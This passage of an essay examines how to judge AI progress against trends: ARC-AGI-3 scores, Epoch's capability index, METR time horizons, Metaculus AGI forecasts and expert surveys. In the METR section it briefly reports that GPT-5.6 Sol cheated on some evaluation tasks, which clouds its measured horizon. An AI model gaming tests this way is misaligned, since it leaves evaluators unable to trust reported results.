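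ARC's designers have some evidence that it measures more than specialised knowledge. When Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people on candidate puzzles for version 2, they found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, or experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles. Version 3 also addresses part of Pfister and Jud's objection, because every experiment in a game counts as a move. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed about half as many moves on average, which a system that mainly tried things at random could not have done.

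Researchers still disagree about which ability limits the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception of the grid isn't the obstacle, because models can win some games once they have the right handmade strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, reading the grid better could raise scores sharply even if planning didn't improve. The wins with handmade strategies show that perception isn't the limit in every game, but they don't show how often it is.

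ARC Prize said in September that Astra had made meaningful progress towards general ability, but did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. Chollet's 2024 criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. An advantage of this criterion is that it doesn't depend on any single test. But, like Marcus's prediction about image models, it sets no limit on how long people may search for such tasks.

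### The case for hard new tests

The best defence of these benchmarks is that older ones can't register new progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They recommend a steady supply of new tests with hidden questions instead of a search for one definitive benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that version 1 was the only benchmark to show precisely when reasoning models arrived. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but scores on version 1 did rise sharply with o3, after years in which much larger language models had barely improved them.

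The S-curve supports this defence only in part. A test on which every model scores 1 per cent is as insensitive as one on which every model scores 99. In May 2025, version 2 could not separate o3 from o3-mini, and a search program from 2020 was only 1.4 points behind them. The older, easier version 1 was a better guide to which model was stronger. Hard tests give an early signal once scores rise above near zero, so forecasters need an easier test until then. Chollet and colleagues tried to provide some of this range by including puzzles of varying difficulty in version 2.

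While scores on a hard test are still near zero, a forecaster can make use of it by writing down in advance what score would be surprising. Chollet did so for version 2 in December 2024, when he suggested that o3 might score below 30 per cent even with a large budget. The released o3 scored 3 per cent, which was consistent with his suggestion, though it was a different version of the model and used less computing. But forecasting one model's score at launch does not predict how long the test will last. On version 3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness. That is on the steep part of the curve, where a later model's score can still show whether an improvement is large or small. In the Provider Adapter harness, the best score can rise by only a tenth of a point.

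## Checking a demonstration against the measured trend

It is easier to judge a new record as an amount of time than as a number of points. To convert one into the other, divide the jump by the earlier rate:

years of progress = size of the jump / earlier gain per year

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in technology, gives the example of a record that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AlQuraishi used the same method to estimate that AlphaFold made 1.8 rounds of progress in one round.

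AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record was not a plausible continuation of it. The researchers examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them. Only ten events caused these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have advanced suddenly, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper limit on the share of trends with such jumps. Even in this sample, on average only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

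Two of the cases come from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, wasn't a jump of that size either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

How far ahead of the trend a demonstration is depends on the shape of the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But compared with the Royal Navy's warships, which had been growing along an even steeper curve, it was only 11 to 13 years early.

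How far a demonstration appears to be ahead of the trend also depends on the task. The 1858 telegraph cable put the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. People who stage AI demonstrations can similarly make progress look faster by picking a task that suits the system.

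Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the 1,600 miles. Grace argues that people could have predicted a similar jump with intercontinental missiles by tracking the speed of rockets.

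### One scale for many benchmarks

A forecaster needs a long record to calculate the earlier rate, but most AI benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the project. Their formula adds two properties of the benchmark to the S-curve used for ARC-AGI:

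score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on the same scale. If one model has been tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another on the medium benchmark and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark allow the easy and hard ones to be compared. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

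The best models' capability rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula contains no dates, so it didn't force this steady growth.

Ho and colleagues then used the trend up to September 2024 to forecast the following year, and the forecast slightly underestimated progress. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just as OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. The trend was therefore a fairly good guide even when an important new method arrived, though this is only one test.

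In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could usually use the scale to detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But they also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 (1 / 0.38). They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate.

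### Why GPT-6 Astra was both a leap and on trend

Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates from data up to 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Using data up to December 2025, it had estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate.

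In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. That was 17 points above GPT-5, which came out just under 13 months earlier, in August 2025, so the rise was about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line, which did not use Astra's score, gives 165.3 for the day Astra launched, with a 90 per cent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was therefore 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks early. AI Impacts would count it as even a moderate jump only if it were about 140 points above the line, nearly six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That threshold is too high to be useful for AI, where being a single year early would be a major surprise.

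Astra's results on individual tests varied much more. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent for Astra and 65.7 for Sol. Astra performed about as well as Sol on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

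Differences in steepness could explain much of this. Astra leads Sol by about six points on Epoch AI's index. If we reverse the S-curve to convert scores into ability, its lead is 3.0 units on ARC-AGI-3 and 0.32 on OSWorld 2.0. If the same general improvement caused both gains, the curve for ARC-AGI-3 must be about nine times as steep as the one for OSWorld 2.0. So a modest general improvement can produce an impressive result on a test with a steep curve.

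Steepness probably doesn't fully explain Astra's lead over Sol. Claude Opus 5 is only half a point from Sol on Epoch AI's index, yet it scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If steepness explained Astra's lead, Opus 5 should have scored only about 10 per cent. Some of the difference could be error, since each index score is uncertain by about three points. But models also have particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on one that used images. Some of Astra's lead may come from a particular strength at this kind of game.

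The leap on ARC-AGI-3 and the steady rise on the index are therefore compatible. A forecaster interested in general ability should rely mainly on the index and barely change their estimate of the rate of progress. But a broad index can miss an important new ability if few of its benchmarks test it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work. The index also doesn't measure speed or price, and equal gains on it may not be equally useful, because its formula determines their size.

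Forecasters can also check later models against Epoch AI's trend line, which reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 166.2 to 176.3. A new record of 170 at that point would fit the trend, however impressive the launch, while a record of 178 would be a good reason to raise the estimated rate.

### Measuring progress in hours of work

METR measures models by the length of tasks they can complete, because points on an index have no everyday meaning. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve shows a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it will fail at some shorter tasks.

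METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times depending on where the trend starts. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The later starting dates are more relevant if progress sped up, but they leave fewer models to fit the trend to. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons closely follow their capability scale, and their growth rate of 0.55 units a year implies a doubling every four to five months. This is not fully independent support for METR's estimates, because Ho and colleagues used METR's figures to convert one scale into the other.

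Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks. On METR's older tasks, which Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. On the newer tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the older tasks imply a doubling every 187 days and the newer ones every 148. In March 2026, a correction by METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, which would narrow this difference but not remove it. The newer tasks may well be the better measure, but comparing an old score for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would mix two scales.

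The tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached that range in June 2026. Sol cheated on some tasks, and its estimated horizon depends on how METR scores those runs. The estimate is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. The scoring rule therefore matters more than the difference between one model and the next. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A later model such as Astra could be far ahead of Sol or only slightly ahead, and METR could not reliably tell which from these tasks.

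### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026) began *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* as a forecast of AI milestones but audited the evidence instead, because the public records did not fit together. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of these, 43 have public estimates of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), 26 have METR horizons, and only seven have both. That is too few to establish how much a given increase in training compute improves capability.

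Which data are missing depends largely on whether a system is open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight systems have a training compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no training compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. A trend based on the seven complete cases would therefore leave out the systems forecasters most want to understand.

Costa also examined how well different versions of a benchmark match. Across seven models that METR tested on both sets of tasks, a doubling of the horizon on the older set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one. With so few models, the confidence interval runs from just over 2 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent distortion between two versions would require testing roughly 23 to 31 models on both.

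Much of the evidence also comes from METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit (73 per cent). These measurements all depend on the same tasks and scoring methods, so an error in those could affect many of them. The percentage probably overstates how much the field depends on METR, because Costa chose systems partly to compare training compute with METR's horizons. The missing data on training compute is a more serious problem. Without that data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new model is better because of its design or because its developer spent more.

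### Better methods or more money

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two with a simple equation:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of methods

If a developer trains the same design with ten times as much compute, its capability rises by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. That equals about eight months of progress at the usual pace of 0.55 units a year, without any new method. By one estimate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, so progress would slow by nearly half if developers stopped increasing training compute. The estimate for methods is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, partly because the 0.168 figure comes from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series.

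Spending more to run a model can also raise its score, as with o3 on ARC-AGI-1. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, OpenAI's Astra scores 43 at its low effort setting, at an average cost of $1.42 per task, and 57 at its maximum setting, at $6.24 per task.

Falling prices can also produce a new success on a fixed budget. Suppose a system solves a certain problem once in 500 attempts on average, a program can check whether a solution is correct, and the developer has $1,000 to spend. At $10 an attempt, the developer can afford 100 attempts and has an 18 per cent chance of a success to announce. If the price falls to $1, it can afford 1,000 attempts and its chance rises to 86 per cent. The lower price is real progress for customers, and better chips or software may have caused it, but a success at that price isn't evidence of a new ability, because the system is no more likely to solve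 the problem on each attempt.

Comparing models that use equal resources helps, but the result depends on which resource is measured. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that at maximum effort Astra produced about 27,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 78,000 for the same score, making Astra almost three times as efficient in tokens. But Astra cost about 60 per cent more to run than Sol, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. Price is the right comparison for predicting how widely people will use a model, but a study of technical progress should compare models that use equal computing power. Token counts are only a rough guide to computing power because a larger model does more computation per token.

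A record that depends on exceptional spending may also be hard to repeat. Grace found little reason for the *Great Eastern*'s size except that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. The ship apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

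## How forecasts have moved after demonstrations, and how they scored

The website Metaculus stores each change in its users' forecasts, so anyone can see how far an estimate moved when a new system appeared and later check whether it was right.

The best-known example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions for a single system. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges talk with it and try to tell it from a person, and score 90 per cent on pronoun puzzles like those in the Winograd test. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

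| Date of reading | Median forecast | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, 2020 | 2055 | 35 years |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 years |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 years |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 years |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | Just over 2 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
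| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

### April 2022

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports that the median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year, then dropped to 2033 in a week. Three advances had just appeared: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose makers argued that developers had been training models inefficiently. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) also mentions Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. But DeepMind published Gato in May, too late to have caused a drop reported on 18 April.

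PaLM is a better candidate for the cause of the shift, because some forecasters named it when they explained why they had changed their minds. One wrote that PaLM confirmed that models keep improving predictably as they grow, and that its results were themselves predictable. An expected result justifies only a small revision, but the crowd had halved its estimate of the time remaining. Either most forecasters had not expected the result, or they had made their earlier estimate carelessly.

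Eliezer Yudkowsky also published a despairing essay about AI risk in the same weeks, and Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility of an information cascade, in which members of a small community adopt one another's alarm. A commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) counted about 60 new forecasters within a few days, an increase of about 20 per cent. If 60 people join 300 and all choose early dates, the new median falls at the old group's 40th percentile, even if nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers could therefore explain part of the fall, and more of it if recent forecasts carry extra weight.

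Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that demonstrations can move forecasts indirectly. He observed that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines", and that they may then change their forecasts because of arguments they could have considered earlier. In such cases the demonstration explains the timing of the change but not its size. His own forecast for the question was two years old when he returned to it that spring.

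Forecasters rarely list their reasons for changing a forecast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, gave four for moving her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. By Alexander's count, one and a half of the four were about GPT models being more impressive than she had expected. The rest were a lower bar for what counts as transformative and corrections to her forecasting model, such as to the price of computing.

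Forecasters also failed to anticipate how much further the crowd would move. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked people to predict the site's later forecast for AGI. When the question closed on 26 April, after the spring's main announcements, the median answer was May 2035. The actual forecast was June 2030. Top forecasters may have expected AGI earlier than the crowd all along, but participants knew whose forecast they were predicting.

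### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Alexander judged from the Metaculus chart that neither had moved the forecast date much. But ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported a date about five years earlier than the top forecasters' figure from the previous July. The two figures come from different groups, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the two releases that the public noticed most may have moved forecasts more than Alexander thought.

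In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, also moved, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The releases may explain the change, but a difference in respondents could also contribute, because each survey draws a largely new group. Only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

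Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast by much more than those 13 years. In 2016, respondents gave a median of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could do every occupation, the median was 2138, 77 years later, although its researchers regarded this as the same question. Because a change of wording can move the answers this far, they are weak evidence of what anyone learned from a demonstration.

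### Always two years away

Between August 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later, although Epoch AI's index of model capability was still rising by about 14 points a year. A forecaster who judged the pace of AI progress from this forecast would have thought it was slowing.

The criteria explain part of this. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to train a modern model on Montezuma's Revenge, and one trader on the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against success because of that game and the requirement for a single unified system. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten of the exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check for a model trained on the web. A system could therefore be able to do all four tasks long before anybody established that it qualified. (A confident statement from its developer would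 be enough, so a public test isn't strictly necessary.)

Fixed criteria can make a forecast date late, but they don't directly explain why it would get later. It may have done so because forecasters thought the chance of a qualifying announcement was about the same every month. A median of 24 months would then imply a monthly chance of 2.8 per cent. If a month passes without an announcement and the chance stays the same, the median is still 24 months away, so the forecast date moves a month later. This fits the readings from October 2025 to June 2026, when the median on the question's page (Anthony, 2020) moved 250 days later in 233 days. It doesn't fit the previous two months, when the date moved by half a year.

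The date then came forward by almost ten months. Metaculus's October 2026 list gives September 2027, with a one in four chance that the date was before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The rules allow this because judges can decide later that an existing system qualified, though some users may not have updated old forecasts. The change followed GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, but as in 2022, it's impossible to tell from the timing alone which of these mattered, if either did.

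The forecast moved differently on Metaculus' harder question, which asks when the first general AI system will arrive. The criteria include answering expert-level questions, solving programming interview problems and assembling a Lego set. The forecast date was about ten years away in March 2023 and four years away in October 2026, so it got about six years closer in three and a half years.

### Scoring the researchers

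Nobody can score a forecast for general AI yet, but the AI Impacts surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, and Alexander graded those forecasts in 2023. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90 per cent range. They gave the right year, 2023, for an AI that could write a high-school history essay.

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than their median dates and none later, and eight of the nine arrived before the earliest date in the respondents' range. ChatGPT reached five of them within three months of the survey, though respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached, such as winning at poker.

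Alexander's comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 group because he graded them after about a year, when a milestone predicted for 2027 could have arrived early but could not yet be late. Even so, if each of the 32 milestones had at most a one in ten chance of arriving before its predicted range, no more than about three would be expected to do so, and eight did.

He suggests that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had a fixed date in mind, none would have moved. The median change was three years. If the event happens in 2023, a group that answers "about six years" will be off by about one year if it was asked in 2016 and about five years if it was asked in 2022.

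Later events have settled some of the longer forecasts. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 group said 2037. Many mathematicians think the unit-distance disproof of May 2026 meets that standard. The 2016 group also expected a robot to beat the best human runners over 5 kilometres in 2026. The winning robot in that year's Beijing half-marathon averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any human has run the distance. The same group expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by 2022. The 2016 survey was therefore forty years too late on mathematics, about right on running and several years too early on laundry, so no single correction for optimism or pessimism would have fixed it.

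### Contests on benchmark scores

Forecasts are easier to score when they predict benchmark results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on the platform Hypermind of the best benchmark scores at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The results were 50.3 and 67.5, both outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. They slightly underestimated the result on a video benchmark and overestimated the result on one that tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering (70.4 predicted, 66.6 achieved).

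The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, published on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The forecasters were still badly wrong about what was possible, since their range left almost no room for a jump. But a single deadline is a poor test of whether people overestimate or underestimate the speed of progress.

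In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, including his own. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4 per cent, at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt calculated at the time that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

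He also assessed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together subject experts and *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on other questions. Both groups had forecast scores for 2024, so in 2023 he used Metaculus' newer forecasts in place of the results. A well-calibrated forecaster should see the outcome exceed their 95th percentile one time in twenty.

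| Group | Chance that MATH exceeds its 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU does |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

By this measure, both groups underestimated the chance of fast progress, and the superforecasters did worse. However, the measure depends on Metaculus being right, and Steinhardt notes that the experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time to use it in their forecasts. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests why skilled generalists might lag. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions about the world, and people who score well by following it may also apply it in a field where it fails.

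Forecasters also underestimated progress towards a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2022, after the Minerva demonstration, Metaculus users shortened their forecast from about ten years to about seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores three years later, in July 2025.

Such misses have not made all forecasters expect AGI soon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among its expert panel and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. These dates are about two decades later than Metaculus's forecast, partly because the institute requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating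 progress.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results. The last column shows the change the median forecaster expected divided by the change that occurred.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected change / actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
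| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Over 600% |

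The benchmark forecasts were far better than those of 2021. A demonstration made the FrontierMath forecast easier. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24 per cent, so anyone who answered afterwards had to predict a rise of only 16 points. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to the test than to the models, because flawed problems may have capped legitimate scores at about 84 per cent.

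Forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate, with some too high and others too low. The median revenue forecast was too low, partly because it started from an outdated figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct start, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the error, and the faster growth accounts for the rest.

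Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, giving 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and the ratings depended on the company's decisions as well as its technology.

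The participants came mostly from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it later did about as well on the survey. People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what follows, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

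Underestimates have continued in 2026. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made new predictions in January. She writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too low. She scored herself with five months of the year left, when a forecast could be shown to be too low but not yet too high.

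### Past trends or basic requirements

Most of the successful benchmark forecasts extended a recent trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, agrees that this works for tasks AI can already do to some degree. He argues that it fails for tasks AI can't yet do, which he expects to provide most of AI's future economic value. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do work for which a programmer could write out the rules. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics or image generation.

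He mainly criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by about 0.7 per cent in ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks, and automation would be worthwhile for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15 per cent, productivity on them rises by 17.6 per cent, and the overall gain is 0.046 × 17.6, or 0.8 per cent. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of existing models. But the 20 per cent includes only tasks that such models could affect. If future systems could affect 60 per cent, the gain would triple.

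As an alternative, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation and data is enough if the learning algorithm is good. The unknown is how much computing it takes to find such an algorithm. He puts the upper limit at 10⁴⁵ operations, based on what evolution could have used, and estimates that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He assumes that the answer is equally likely to lie in each factor of ten up to the limit, and expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030. From 10³⁰, that covers three of the remaining 15 factors of ten:

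3 / (45 − 30) = 20 per cent

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

One advantage of the calculation is that a new demonstration hardly affects it. But it depends heavily on the limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same reasoning would give 60 per cent before halving. Cotra's longer model also started from the brain's computing power, and her date still moved by 12 years within two years.

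The evidence supports Erdil's criticism of extending the trend better than it supports his alternative, reasoning from computation. Extending the trend failed on MATH in 2022, when the best score was 7 per cent, and would have failed on ARC-AGI-2, where scores rose from 3 to 95 per cent in sixteen months. It worked well on most benchmarks in 2025. However, a forecaster may know that a near-zero score could suddenly rise without knowing when it will, and reasoning from computation has produced few dated predictions that anyone can score. An early one is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029.

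Erdil did predict an order of events. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement, since evolution has had much longer to refine perception and movement in people. The mathematical results of 2026 and the continued need for remote operators in household robots are together good evidence for this. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected the opposite order.

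### From the laboratory to ordinary work

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagree about how soon a laboratory success becomes a useful product. Narayanan thinks AI systems must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences and few people want to be the first to try. Cotra thinks training on games, code and simulations may transfer to other work, so a system could already have most of the necessary skill when an organisation starts using it.

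Narayanan treats reliability as something to measure separately from capability, while Cotra suspects that models lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes, and could become reliable quickly if they gained them. If the household robot retried every failed step once, its success rate per step would rise from 95 per cent to 99.75 per cent. But if it noticed only half of its failures, the rate would rise to just 97.4 per cent, so the ability to notice mistakes must itself be reliable.

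The history of self-driving cars supports Narayanan's view, as does METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests. Revenue growth is some evidence against a slow spread, since customers paid for AI much sooner than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. But they may be paying for work where mistakes do little harm, and Narayanan already expected AI to do well there. Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that skill can transfer from one game to another, but going from games to office work is a much larger step.

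Narayanan said he would be convinced by an agent that could reliably do something like plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He also said that a general assistant that worked out of the box by 2026 would be a big shift. As further evidence, he and Cotra both wanted AI companies to disclose how far their own staff defer to AI systems. A more direct test would be to record an agent's success rate on its first day in an unfamiliar workplace and again after several months of learning there. Cotra's view predicts a high rate from the start, while Narayanan's predicts that most of the improvement will come on the job.
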